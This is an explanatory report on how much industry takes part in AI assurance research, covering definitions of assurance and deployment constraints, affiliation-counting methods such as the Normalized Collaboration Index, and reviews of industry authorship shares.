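# Industry involvement in AI assurance research and whether studies address deployment constraints

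## What AI assurance research is and why industry's part in it matters

Artificial intelligence (AI) assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that an AI system meets stated requirements, such as safety, reliability or fairness. Companies that build AI systems do some of this work, as do organisations that buy and run them, and specialist firms sell it as a service. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the number of companies in the British AI assurance market at more than 524 and their gross value added in 2024 at about £1.01 billion.

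These services draw on research in which people at universities, companies and non-profit organisations devise tests, proofs, audit procedures and report templates. A common complaint is that too few of these researchers work in industry, and that their methods therefore ignore the limits under which real systems run. The complaint contains several separate claims, and checking them requires some agreement on what counts as assurance, as industry and as a limit on real systems.

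### Assurance, evaluation and certification

The term "assurance" came to AI from accountancy. In the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), it means measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of a system. Measuring means gathering data on how the system functions, and evaluating means assessing its risks and impacts, for instance against agreed benchmarks. Communicating means giving the findings to the people who must decide whether to rely on the system. Test results that a developer keeps private may improve the product, but they give customers and regulators no grounds for confidence.

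Some researchers define the term more broadly. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) describes a process, applied at every stage of engineering, that ensures a system's outcomes are valid, explainable to a layman, ethical, unbiased and fair, among other qualities. The narrower definition used here does not fix these requirements in advance, so a study of whether a car brakes in time counts as assurance research even if it does not address explainability.

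Researchers also disagree about how assurance differs from auditing. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" only for an examination of outcomes, usually done after deployment to find fault. It uses "assurance" for work that also covers how the system was built, continues throughout the system's life and aims to improve it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for something much closer to that definition of assurance, including staff interviews, governance records and continuous monitoring. A reader who searches for only one of the two terms will miss part of the literature.

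Evaluation is narrower than either. It measures what a model or system does on chosen tests, and its results are one source of evidence for assurance. ISO's *Conformity assessment* page describes certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements, and lists testing as a separate activity. Under the ISO vocabulary reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a statement of conformity, such as a certificate, does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee.

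For example, a car might have a camera that feeds a neural network, a program trained on labelled images to pick out pedestrians.

- *Evaluation:* engineers run the network on 20,000 road images and find that it misses one pedestrian in 200 by day and one in 40 at night.
- *Assurance:* the manufacturer combines those figures with a record of where the training images came from, an analysis of what the car does when the network fails and a plan for monitoring cars on the road. It then puts the whole case before someone who can challenge it.
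- *Certification:* an independent body checks the case against published requirements and signs a certificate.

Certification requires standards that fit the technology, and those for learned software were slow to develop. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, found that as of 2021 no certification method in this strict sense existed for machine-learning software. The main road-vehicle standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning components. A newer one, ISO/PAS 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned. These are harder to address for the camera, because its network can run exactly as trained and still misread an overturned lorry. Tambon and colleagues judged that the newer standard then lacked strict criteria for such failures.

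### Which research counts

Assurance research, as used here, covers four fields. One is the verification and certification of machine learning, which includes mathematical proofs that a model stays within safe bounds and systematic searches for inputs on which it fails. Tambon and colleagues reviewed 217 papers, most of them in this field, and found that only 14 proposed a direct route to certification. The rest addressed obstacles to certification, such as models that cannot signal when they do not recognise an input.

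Research on robustness and security is about how a model behaves when its inputs differ from its training data, whether by accident or because of an attacker. Each security study relies on a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, can reach and can change. A third literature covers fairness and tools for documentation and audit. It includes many studies of practitioners. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 empirical studies in which researchers interviewed, surveyed or observed people who work on AI in companies.

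The evaluation of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, is the youngest of the four fields. Researchers build benchmarks, try to provoke harmful behaviour and measure dangerous capabilities, often on models they can access only through a company's interface. The fields overlap, so a method that flags unfamiliar images could appear as verification, robustness or security research, depending on the conference.

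### Who counts as industry

"Industry" here means companies. An author counts as industry-affiliated if they name a company as their employer on the paper, even if they also hold other posts. This rule is easy to apply, but it covers a more mixed group than the word "industry" suggests.

Industry authors include researchers in corporate laboratories, even those who prove theorems and never meet a product team, and founders of start-ups that have no customers yet. They also include employees of specialist assurance firms, who often assess systems from the outside. Assurance providers have told the UK government that lack of access to information about their clients' systems is a barrier to their work. A company affiliation therefore does not prove that an author has inside knowledge of a deployed system.

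Non-profit evaluators count as outside industry because of who employs their researchers, even where companies pay the evaluators. According to Brundage and colleagues, organisations that assess AI generally get their funding from a mixture of philanthropy and payments from frontier AI companies (those whose general-purpose systems are at or near the state of the art). The mixture varies. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, states that it has taken no funding from AI companies but uses significant free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of a language model. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, the non-profit relies primarily on donors. Affiliation alone cannot establish whether such organisations are independent of industry.

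A professor with a part-time company post may be counted as academic in one paper and as industry in the next, depending on which employers each paper names. Counting rules also differ for papers with both academic and industry affiliations. Consulting may not show in an affiliation. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, discloses its authors' active consulting and research partnerships with industry, and reports that no author interviewed anyone about a project on which that author was consulting.

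Two of the works already introduced show that authors' affiliations can be a poor guide to industry involvement. The review by Tambon and colleagues lists only authors at two Canadian universities, but it was funded through a project with Thales Canada, Bell Textron, CAE and Bombardier as industrial partners. The paper by Brundage and colleagues counts as industry-involved by the usual measure because its authors include people at Brave Software and the AI Underwriting Company, but none of them lists a frontier AI developer as their employer.

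The meaning of "third party" varies just as much. Kim and colleagues apply it to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include someone from another department of the same company. *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (2024) is stricter, requiring that the auditor have no obligation to or contractual relationship with the target of the audit. A non-profit under contract to the developer therefore counts as a third party only under the first definition.

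### What a deployment constraint is

A deployment constraint is a limit set by real use. It can apply to the system or to the people who have to assess it, and a method that meets the system's constraints can still be useless to those people.

For systems that move, such as cars and drones, the main constraints are response time and hardware. They have to act before the situation changes, using a chip that fits their limits on space, power and heat. Batarseh and colleagues single out real-time assurance as especially difficult. Delay and the cost of computing and salaries matter nearly everywhere. The UK government's roadmap cites a survey on security certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme. In that survey, certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out of the scheme because of the expense.

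An assessor may lack access to the data, because they are personal, commercially confidential or lost, and may also lack access to the model. Brundage and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where the assessor can only send inputs and read outputs, from white-box access, where the assessor can also inspect the model's internal parameters and computations. A method that needs white-box access may work well in a university laboratory on a freely downloadable model but be of no use to an outside evaluator who has only black-box access.

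At scale, even a small error rate produces many errors. Inputs change with the seasons, users' habits and attackers' tactics, and the system may change too. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it.

The last two kinds of constraint are staff skills and regulation. Staff must be able to apply a method and interpret its output. British assurance providers report difficulty finding employees who combine technical, legal and governance knowledge. Regulation can specify what evidence a company must produce, but it can also restrict access to evidence, as when rules on cross-border data transfers stop a foreign auditor from examining a system remotely.

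### Four levels of addressing a constraint

A study can address a deployment constraint to different degrees. It can *name* the constraint, for instance in a paragraph on future work. It can *build the constraint into its assumptions*, so that the method satisfies it in theory. It can *test under the constraint*, with experiments in conditions that reproduce it. Or it can *show the method working in a live system*, with real users and consequences.

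Batarseh and colleagues devised a scoring scheme for assurance papers that is a rough precedent for the four levels. It awards up to ten points, including one for methods that suit large real-world systems and one for an actual application. Because the points are added together, a paper can make up for a missing application by supplying a dataset. The four levels do not allow such trade-offs, and they apply to one constraint at a time.

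Suppose that the car from the earlier example needs a detector of unfamiliar inputs. When the camera shows something unlike the training images, the detector should raise a flag so that a backup function can take over. The camera delivers 20 frames a second, and the detector has to finish with one frame before the next arrives, which leaves it 50 milliseconds. At 100 kilometres an hour the car covers about 1.4 metres in that time. The detector works by running the pedestrian network several times with small random changes and treating disagreement between the runs as a sign of unfamiliarity. (All the figures are invented.)

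A research group tries the method with ten runs per frame and catches 95% of the unfamiliar images. Each run takes 2 milliseconds on the group's graphics card, so a frame takes 20. On the car's own chip, each run takes 12 milliseconds, so a frame takes 120 and the method flags an image 70 milliseconds after the deadline. The group mentions in its paper that vehicles need fast responses, which names the constraint, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the method meets it.

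A second group designs the detector around the limit. It takes the figure of 12 milliseconds per run from the chip's data sheet, allows four runs, or 48 milliseconds, and accepts that the detector now catches only 88%. But nobody has yet timed anything on the chip.

The next study does so while the chip carries its normal load. One frame in 50 finishes late because the parking sensors share the same processor. At 20 frames a second, that is a late result every two and a half seconds. Neither an average running time nor a test with nothing else running on the chip would have revealed these delays.

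Finally, a manufacturer puts the detector into cars on public roads. Snow covers the lens, and a new supplier's camera renders colours differently. The detector also raises a false alarm on one frame in a thousand, a rate that looked harmless in the earlier experiments. At 72,000 frames an hour, it sends the car into its backup mode 72 times an hour, and drivers switch the function off. The road trial shows that the detector can run in a live car, but that its false alarms make it unusable there.

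The levels do not rank studies by merit. The second group's design may be the most useful of the four contributions, since the others can build on it. A road trial that settles the question of response time may not address cost or regulation.

### The complaint as an argument

With these terms in place, the complaint can be set out as four premises:

1. Companies are under-represented among the authors of AI assurance research.
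2. Much of that research ignores deployment constraints.
3. The shortage of company authors causes the neglect of constraints.
4. Collaboration with industry would correct the neglect without costing the research its independence.

The claims that companies are under-represented in AI assurance research and that studies ignore deployment constraints need different kinds of evidence. Judging the first requires comparing companies' share of assurance research with a benchmark, such as their share of all AI research or of the AI systems in use, and the choice of benchmark can change the answer. Judging the second depends on what a study must do to count as addressing a constraint. A paper that builds a time limit into its design but doesn't test it ignores the limit only if testing is required.

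The causal premise does not follow from the two before it. Company authors and attention to deployment constraints could both be scarce for a common reason, such as the difficulty of publishing anything about a confidential system. Researchers can also study real conditions without working for a company. Kim and five colleagues, all at Carnegie Mellon University, tried their framework on a document-tagging tool in a large private firm and a housing-allocation tool in a public agency.

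Tambon and colleagues ended their certification review by urging closer ties between academia and industry. The UK government has noted that new assurance methods will need input from AI developers, while forums for joint research remain few. Independence is harder to secure. Outside evaluators need a developer's cooperation to see its next model, and Brundage and colleagues point out that this can pressure evaluators to avoid findings that might lead the developer to withdraw access.

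## How author affiliations are counted

Whether companies are under-represented among assurance research authors depends partly on how affiliations are counted. Measuring their share requires choosing a rule for papers that university and company researchers wrote together, finding out where each author worked, and deciding what to do when that information is missing. These choices can shift the measured share by ten percentage points or more.

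### Counting rules

Take five invented papers with the following authors:

1. four academics
2. three academics and one company author
3. one academic and three company authors
4. two company authors
5. five academics, one of whom has a second post at a company

Any-author counting treats a paper as industry-involved if at least one author has a company affiliation. Papers 2 to 5 qualify, which gives 80%. Ignoring second affiliations excludes paper 5 and lowers the figure to 60%. Company-only counting excludes any paper with an academic author, which leaves only paper 4, or 20%.

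Fractional counting divides each paper among sectors according to their share of its authors. Companies receive a quarter of paper 2, three-quarters of paper 3 and all of paper 4, which adds up to two papers out of five, or 40%. If the author with two posts counts as half a company author, companies gain another tenth of a paper and their share rises to 42%.

The share of all authors ignores the boundaries between papers. The five papers have 19 authors, of whom six work only for companies, so the figure is 32%, or 34% with the extra half. (Counting the author with two posts wholly as a company author would give 44% under the fractional rule and 37% of all authors.)

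Some researchers divide credit for a paper among institutions instead of people. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025), which compares countries' output at three machine-learning conferences, gives each of a paper's *k* different affiliations 1/*k* of the credit. If papers 2, 3 and 5 each list one university and one company, the company gets half the credit for each, even though it employs only one author in four on paper 2.

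| Rule | Second post ignored | Second post counted |
|---|---|---|
| Any-author | 60% | 80% |
| Company-only | 20% | 20% |
| Fractional, by author | 40% | 42% |
| Fractional, by institution | 40% | 50% |
| Share of all authors | 32% | 34% |

Any-author counting suits a search for papers on which someone might have known a company's conditions first-hand, though one such person among twenty authors may have had little say. Fractional counting comes closer to measuring how much of the work companies did, but it assumes that authors contribute equally. Long author lists strongly affect the share of all authors, because one company report with 200 authors counts as much as 40 university papers with five authors each.

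Any-author counting can give industry a smaller share than fractional counting does. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities. By the any-author rule, the companies had 35 papers for every 100 from the universities. Fractional counting raised that to 43, because the universities shared more of their authorship with outside institutions. Strauss and colleagues also assigned each author a single affiliation, preferring one of the eleven institutions in their study when an author listed several. A professor at another university with a second post at Microsoft would therefore count entirely as Microsoft's.

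### Reading affiliations from PDFs

Before applying any of these rules, researchers have to turn the affiliations that authors type into a list of universities and companies. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) lists earlier studies of AI that did this by comparing text, for example by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one name into another. This catches misspellings, but it treats "MIT" and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" as very different names.

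Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, developed a more elaborate procedure to find mixed papers, those with at least one academic and at least one company affiliation. They studied two large AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, from 2010 to 2023. Because databases covered these conferences poorly, they downloaded all 20,549 papers themselves, 12,517 from AAAI and 8,032 from IJCAI. They then identified the mixed papers in five steps.

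1. GROBID, a program that recognises the parts of a scientific paper, extracted the lines in which authors state their affiliations. Many of these lines also contained departments and postal addresses.
2. S2AFF, a language-processing model, picked out the institution's name and looked for it in the Research Organization Registry (ROR), an open register of research organisations. Yamauchi and Katsurai accepted a match only if its score exceeded 0.9. Of 25,581 distinct lines, 22,408 passed, and these reduced to 2,648 institutions.
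3. The registry assigns each organisation one of eight types, including education, government, non-profit and company. Only companies counted as industry, so hospitals, government laboratories and non-profits all went into the academic group.
4. For the 3,173 lines without an accepted match, three classifiers each made a judgement. One consulted a list of labelled institutions, then searched for seven fragments such as "Universi" and "Dept.", and treated everything else as industry. Another entered the name in Google and looked for academic or government domains among the top three results. A third, a statistical model, had learned from institutions whose type was already in the registry.
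5. Where the classifiers agreed, Yamauchi and Katsurai accepted the answer. Where they disagreed, four people opened the papers and searched for the institution online. This took about 35 hours for 1,842 institutions.

The procedure identified 1,919 mixed papers, about 9% of the total. Its main strength is the amount of human checking, which covered the names on which the three classifiers disagreed. Yamauchi and Katsurai report no hand check of the names on which all three agreed, so errors there would go unnoticed. Such errors are plausible for companies, because only 1,204 of the 31,785 institutions used to build the statistical model were companies.

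The published counts are also inconsistent. Yamauchi and Katsurai report 3,970 unanimous decisions and 1,842 split ones, a total of 5,812, although only the 3,173 unmatched lines should have reached the classifiers. The total is close to 5,821, the sum of those lines and the 2,648 matched institutions, so the 3,970 may include institutions that the registry had already classified.

Every institution is classified as either academic or industrial, with no "unknown" category. If GROBID misses the line naming a company, a paper with both academic and industrial affiliations is counted as academic. Yamauchi and Katsurai acknowledge such omissions. They also note that S2AFF's published recall, the proportion of true matches it finds, is 98.3%, but was measured on carefully prepared data rather than GROBID's output.

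### Classifying preprints with a language model

Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, covered about six times as many papers with far less manual work. They collected about 127,000 papers posted between 2021 and 2025 in the artificial intelligence category (cs.AI) of arXiv, a server where researchers share papers, often before peer review.

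For each paper, their program first looked up the authors' institutions in OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly works. If OpenAlex did not have the paper, the program searched the paper's web version on arXiv for names, affiliations and e-mail addresses. It then sent the authors and affiliations to GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, with instructions to sort the institutions and label the paper academic, industry, mixed or unknown.

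When the model found no academic or industrial institution, the program made a second request that included the domains of the authors' e-mail addresses. In one case the affiliations had run together and the model could not read them, but an address at bu.edu identified Boston University. The rules for this step treat domains such as .edu, .ac and .gov as academic and domains such as .com, .ai and .io as industrial, and leave some .org domains as unknown. A non-profit evaluator with an .ai address could therefore be counted as a company. The listed rules also make no exception for personal addresses at Gmail and similar services.

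Maganur and Kejriwal compared the labels with their own reading of 100 papers. The e-mail step raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 87% to 93%. Two larger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 94% and 91%. The researchers chose GPT-4o-mini because it was cheap, costing $19.62 to label the whole collection.

The model classified 93% of the 100 test papers correctly, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. One of the four permitted labels is "unknown", which is correct when the input contains no usable affiliation. The model can therefore be 93% accurate and still leave a large part of the collection unclassified.

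The account of the test also has an error, in either the dates or a model's name. Maganur and Kejriwal say they tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in September and October 2024, but Epoch AI's table of models gives its release date as 25 March 2025. The labels in the final dataset came from GPT-4o-mini, so the error does not affect them, but it makes the comparison between models hard to rely on.

### Papers with no known affiliation

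Of the 44,832 papers from 2025, 16,462 (37%) remained unknown after both steps, up from 28% in 2023. How researchers handle these papers matters more than a few points of accuracy on the rest.

If papers with unknown affiliations stay in the total, the 7,441 papers labelled mixed make up 17% of the papers from 2025. That share is certainly too low, because it treats every unknown paper as not mixed. Dropping the unknown papers raises the share to 26%. Poleg's *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors* does this in a chart based on OpenAlex, where the total includes only AI articles with at least one identified institution. Leaving out unknown papers distorts the result only if they differ from the rest.

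Maganur and Kejriwal took a third approach. They inspected a random sample of 50 unknown papers from each year by hand and could assign all of them to a sector. In the 2025 sample, 62% were academic, 30% mixed and 8% from industry alone. They then randomly labelled the remaining unknown papers in the same proportions. This raised the number of mixed papers in 2025 to 12,380, or 28% of the total.

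Reassigning the unknown papers gave about the same result for 2025 as dropping them would have. For 2023, dropping them would have put the mixed share at 30% instead of 25%, because 82% of the unknown papers in that year's sample were academic, compared with 63% of the classified ones.

The hand samples are small, so estimates based on them are imprecise. Each paper in the 2025 sample represents about 329 others, and 15 mixed papers out of 50 is compatible with a true share between roughly 19% and 44%. The mixed share of all papers from 2025 could therefore be anywhere from 24% to 33%.

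Trends are even less reliable. The number of mixed papers rose by 16% from 2024 to 2025 before reassignment and by 48% after it. Much of that difference comes from five papers, because the hand sample contained ten mixed papers in 2024 and 15 in 2025. If it had contained ten in both years, the increase after reassignment would have been about 28%.

### Gaps in the databases

People could classify the sampled papers by looking at them, which suggests that most of the missing affiliations were in the papers but had not reached the data. The way OpenAlex's software links affiliations to the ROR register explains part of this. According to OpenAlex's *Institutions*, a trained model proposes institutions, a monthly set of rules corrects common mistakes, and the register's own matching tool fills remaining gaps. On a standard benchmark, the combined process finds about 92% of the institutions,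 and about 93% of its matches are correct. But OpenAlex last trained the model in April 2023, so organisations that joined the register later depend on the other two steps. This makes AI start-ups in particular harder to count.

Matching is also less reliable for companies in general. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* reports precision above 98% and recall above 90% for most academic institutions, but warns that errors can be especially severe for companies and small institutes. These tend to have few publications for the model to learn from and short names made of common words. For instance, a company called Optical Sciences receives papers from the University of Arizona's Optical Sciences Center, which has no entry in the register. Such errors inflate the count of company authors, while missing entries for companies reduce it.

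False company affiliations can arise in other ways too. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, shows a record in which the software combined an author's real affiliation with organisations from the funding statement and with others that had no apparent connection to the paper, including a South Korean pharmaceutical company. The review also cites a finding that more than 60% of OpenAlex records lack some or all of their institutional information.

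The gaps also vary over time. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, examined more than 13 million articles in journals from 25 publishers. In OpenAlex's September 2025 edition, 95% of articles from 2023 had an identified institution, but only 61% of those from 2025 did. In the next edition, the figures were 84% and 54%. Jahn attributes the fall partly to publishers that do not supply affiliations to Crossref, a shared registry of publication data, and partly to technical problems at OpenAlex. These were mostly not AI papers, and preprints reach the database by other routes. Still, the industry share counted for past years may change from one edition to the next even when the papers are the same.

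For research on advanced AI, a missing company can matter more than a general loss of coverage. Strauss and colleagues found no papers in OpenAlex from Anthropic, one of the leading developers of language models. Because OpenAlex omits work that companies publish only on their own websites, they collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's publications from those sites instead. They did not do this for Meta, and say that their sample therefore probably understates corporate research. A count of assurance papers based on OpenAlex alone would miss much of what Anthropic publishes on the safety of its models, and would exaggerate the case that industry is absent.

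### The Normalized Collaboration Index

Even with perfect data, a count of mixed papers is hard to interpret because larger teams are more likely to be mixed. If one author in five worked for a company and teams formed at random, 59% of four-author teams and 74% of six-author teams would include people from both sectors. In the papers collected by Maganur and Kejriwal, the average team grew from 4.4 authors in 2021 to 5.5 in 2025, so the share of mixed papers could have risen without any change in people's willingness to work across sectors.

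To correct for this, Maganur and Kejriwal use a Normalized Collaboration Index (NCI), which divides the observed share of mixed papers by the share expected if authors were drawn at random. A value of one means mixed papers are as common as expected by chance, and a lower value means they are rarer.

The expected share depends on three quantities: *a*, the proportion of authors who are academics; *i*, the proportion who work for companies; and *k*, the number of authors on the paper. The probability that a randomly drawn team is mixed is:

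P(k) = 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ − (1 − i)ᵏ + (1 − a − i)ᵏ

The formula subtracts from 1 the probability of drawing no academics and the probability of drawing no company authors. This counts teams with neither twice, so the last term adds their probability back once. For each month, Maganur and Kejriwal average the result over all papers, using each paper's actual number of authors.

If 80% of authors are academics and 20% work for companies, a randomly drawn team of five has a 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, chance of including no academics and a 0.8⁵, or 32.8%, chance of including no company authors. Everyone belongs to one of the two sectors, so the last term is zero and the expected share of mixed papers is 67.2%. If the observed share is 20%, the index is 0.20 divided by 0.672, or 0.30.

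Maganur and Kejriwal found monthly index values typically between 0.23 and 0.37, with no sustained rise over the five years. Reassigning the unknown papers raised the typical range to between 0.33 and 0.47. The index was also below one in each subfield they examined. Its median was 0.29 in computational linguistics, 0.27 in machine learning and 0.21 in human–computer interaction, the only one of the three in which it rose over time.

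The lower range is partly an artefact of missing data. Before reassignment, an unknown paper counts in the total as not mixed, but its authors still raise the expected number of mixed papers, so the index falls when more affiliations are missing. In December 2025, when only 12 of more than 3,000 papers had a mixed label, the index dropped to 0.006. Maganur and Kejriwal rightly treat that month as incomplete and exclude it from their trend analysis. The range after reassignment is the better estimate, though the small hand samples make it uncertain.

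The expected share of mixed papers also depends on a guess. Maganur and Kejriwal did not determine each author's employer on mixed papers, and assumed that half the authors came from each sector. Together with their counts and average team sizes, this assumption implies that about 28% of all authors work for companies. If companies supplied only a quarter of the authors on mixed papers, the figure would be about 20%. For a team of five, the expected share of mixed papers would then fall from 81% to 67%, and an observed share of 20% would give an index of 0.30 instead of 0.25. This would narrow the gap between the expected and observed shares, but most of it would remain.

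### What random mixing leaves out

The larger difficulty is the comparison with random teams. Maganur and Kejriwal conclude from the low index that academic and industry researchers collaborate less than chance would predict, and suggest that the cost of computing may be keeping them apart. But researchers work with their supervisors, students and nearby colleagues, most of whom have the same employer, rather than with people drawn from a worldwide pool. A physics department and a history department at one university would also score well below one, as would two universities on opposite sides of a city.

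*Understanding Team Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence from the perspective of Geographic Distance* (2020) reports that 38.4% of AI publications in 2019 came from more than one institution, so the other 61.6% could not be mixed. If the expected share of mixed papers is 67.2%, as in the example above, the index could not exceed roughly 0.57, even if every multi-institution paper combined a university with a company.

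If the partner institutions on these papers were chosen at random, and 20% of the available institutions were companies, neither sector would be avoiding the other. With two institutions per paper, 32% of these papers would be mixed, which is 12% of all papers and gives an index of 0.18. With three institutions per paper, the index would be 0.27. The values measured before reassignment overlap with this range, and those measured afterwards lie above it, which would mean that universities and companies collaborate slightly more than random choice predicts.

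That conclusion would be too strong, because the calculation combines 2019 publications with invented proportions. Papers from 2025 have larger teams and probably involve more institutions, which would raise the values that blind choice produces. The calculation does show that an index far below one can arise without any barrier between the sectors.

Researchers who study collaboration between men and women have met the same problem. *Gender Disparities in Science?* (2017), an analysis of computer scientists, compares real collaborations with random ones but warns that its baseline assumes anyone can work with anyone. If women are concentrated in certain subfields, they will appear to prefer working with each other even if they choose co-authors without regard to gender. *Gender-based homophily in collaborations across a heterogeneous scholarly landscape* (2019) deals with this by reshuffling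 authors while keeping team sizes and the make-up of each field fixed. In economics, its measure of same-gender collaboration was 0.11, of which the structure of the field alone would produce 0.02. Most of an effect can therefore remain under a better baseline, but there is no way to know in advance whether it will.

Another method keeps the co-author network fixed and reshuffles only the researchers' labels. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) does this for race and gender in computer science. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) does it for researchers in AI safety and AI ethics, and finds far more collaboration within each group than the reshuffled labels would produce.

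For universities and companies, reshuffling the labels of whole institutions would be a fairer test than reshuffling those of individuals, because it would keep colleagues together. Reshuffling individuals would label some members of a laboratory as company employees and others as academics, so the real data would again look unusually divided by comparison. If the real data still had fewer mixed papers than the data reshuffled by institution, that would be evidence of a divide between the sectors beyond people's tendency to work with colleagues.

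Maganur and Kejriwal did not run such a test, so the lack of a trend is also ambiguous. When a team adds a second doctoral student from the same university, the expected share of mixed papers rises, but a mixed paper does not become more likely. The index can therefore stay flat or fall even as collaboration between institutions becomes more open to companies.

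## The share of industry authors in assurance and evaluation research

Four reviews of AI research relevant to assurance recorded where the reviewed papers' authors work. Tambon and colleagues covered the certification of machine learning. *Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems* (Martínez-Fernández, Bogner and colleagues, 2021) covers research on building, testing and maintaining software with AI components. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) covers research on finding, reducing and explaining bias in software. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* covers studies in which practitioners took part.

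A fifth review, *Security Assurance Cases* (Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato, 2020), offers a comparison from outside AI. It covers research on structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is secure.

| Review | Subject | Period of publication | Papers | What counts as industry involvement | Industry-involved papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tambon and colleagues | Certification of machine learning, mainly for transport | January 2015 to September 2020 | 217 | A company author or an explicit industrial grant | About 40% |
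| Martínez-Fernández and colleagues | Software engineering for AI | January 2010 to March 2020 | 248 | At least one company author | 101 (40.7%) |
| Nepomuceno and Petrillo | Fairness in software | Up to September 2025 | 95 | At least one company author | 13 (14%) |
| *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* | Responsible AI in companies | 2019 to August 2025 | 161 | At least one company author | About 20% |
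| Mohamad and colleagues | Security assurance cases, not specific to AI | 2004 to January 2019 | 51 | At least one company author | 12 (24%) |

All five reviews use any-author counting, and none of them treats language-model evaluation, benchmarks or auditing as a field of its own.

### Certification and software engineering

Tambon and colleagues found industry involvement in 40% of 217 papers, or about 87, based on authors' affiliations and any industrial grants the papers mentioned. The figure combines the two, so it could include a paper written entirely at a university with some company funding. If 12 of the 87 papers qualified only through a grant, the share with company authors would be about 35%.

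The search also favoured subjects close to industry. Tambon and colleagues required a transport term such as "automotive" or "avionic" in the title, abstract or keywords, because searching for "certification" alone brought up irrelevant papers, such as those on educational certificates. They also excluded techniques that could not be applied to transport. Car and aircraft manufacturers need approval for their products, so they have an obvious interest in such research. A search centred on medical software might have produced a different share.

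The survey by Martínez-Fernández and colleagues covers more than assurance, although assurance topics are prominent in it. They could assign quality goals, such as safety or accuracy, to 190 of the 248 papers. Goals related to dependability and safety made up 179 of the 378 mentions. The 40.7% figure applies to the whole collection, including work on requirements and maintenance.

Martínez-Fernández and colleagues considered this share unusually high for software engineering. They cite shares of 25.6% in a review of quality requirements in agile development and 28.7% in a review of open-source software ecosystems. Mohamad and colleagues found a similar share, 24%, for security assurance cases. Companies therefore seem to have taken part in research on engineering AI up to 2020 at least as often as in comparable research on other software.

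The survey by Martínez-Fernández and colleagues may understate industry's share because they counted research centres as academic. Three of the survey's eight authors work at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for applied research. Under the survey's rule, a paper by these three would count as academic even if it came from a project for a manufacturer.

Industry involvement also varied with the first author's location, from 48.6% for Europe and 45.5% for North America to 21.8% for Asia. It was 46.5% for the United States and 8.7% for China, but only about a tenth of the papers had a first author in China, so the Chinese figure represents about two papers. The gap between continents is more reliable, and it means that a field's overall share depends partly on where its researchers live. If half of a field's papers came from Asia and half from Europe and North America, these regional rates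 would give it an industry share of about 34%.

### Fairness and responsible AI

Of the 95 papers on software fairness that Nepomuceno and Petrillo classified, 82 were purely academic, 13 were mixed and none were written by companies alone. They counted a paper as academic if all its authors belonged to universities or research centres, and as industrial if all of them belonged to companies.

The review's selection method may have lowered the share of industry authors. The review searched Scopus, a database of mainly peer-reviewed literature, for computer science papers with both "software" and "fairness" in the title, abstract or keywords. A study of bias in a hiring model would not appear unless it also mentioned software there. Of the 1,722 results, the review kept only peer-reviewed papers of at least eight pages, which excluded preprints, company reports and short accounts of industrial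 experience.

Martínez-Fernández and colleagues instead began with 21 papers from a Scopus search and followed references and citations in two rounds, which added 227 more. Many of these were arXiv preprints, and the researchers warn that reviews restricted to the usual digital libraries will miss such work. If company researchers are more likely than academics to publish only a preprint, part of the gap between 41% and 14% comes from the search method. Neither review provides the data to calculate how much.

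*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reports that 87% of its papers involve academic researchers and about 20% involve researchers at companies. These figures add up to about 107%, so at least about 7% of the papers involve both. At most 13% have no academic author.

Here too, authorship is a poor measure of contact with industry. Practitioners took part in all 161 studies, but only about 32 had company researchers as authors.

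If anything, the way the reviewers selected papers may have raised the 20% figure. They started from 45 papers they already knew. All nine reviewers had published studies of this kind, and five of them work at Microsoft Research. They then searched databases and followed citations, which would have reduced any bias towards their own and their colleagues' work but may not have removed it.

### AI safety

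AI safety research overlaps with assurance, since much of it tests advanced models or looks for ways to control them. But it also includes theoretical work that produces no evidence about any particular system. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counts AI safety articles using a machine-learning model trained to recognise them.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 AI safety articles published between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. All its counts are estimates because its definition of AI safety is very broad and the model used to identify articles produces some false positives.

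ETO lists the most productive companies but gives no share for industry as a whole. From 2019 to 2024, American organisations had authors on 11,829 articles, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The counts for the ten leading companies add up to 1,787, so together they had authors on at most about 3% of articles, and fewer if they shared any papers. The company in first place, presumably Google, had 363 articles, followed by Microsoft with 326, IBM with 241 and Amazon with 194. Carnegie Mellon University had 646.

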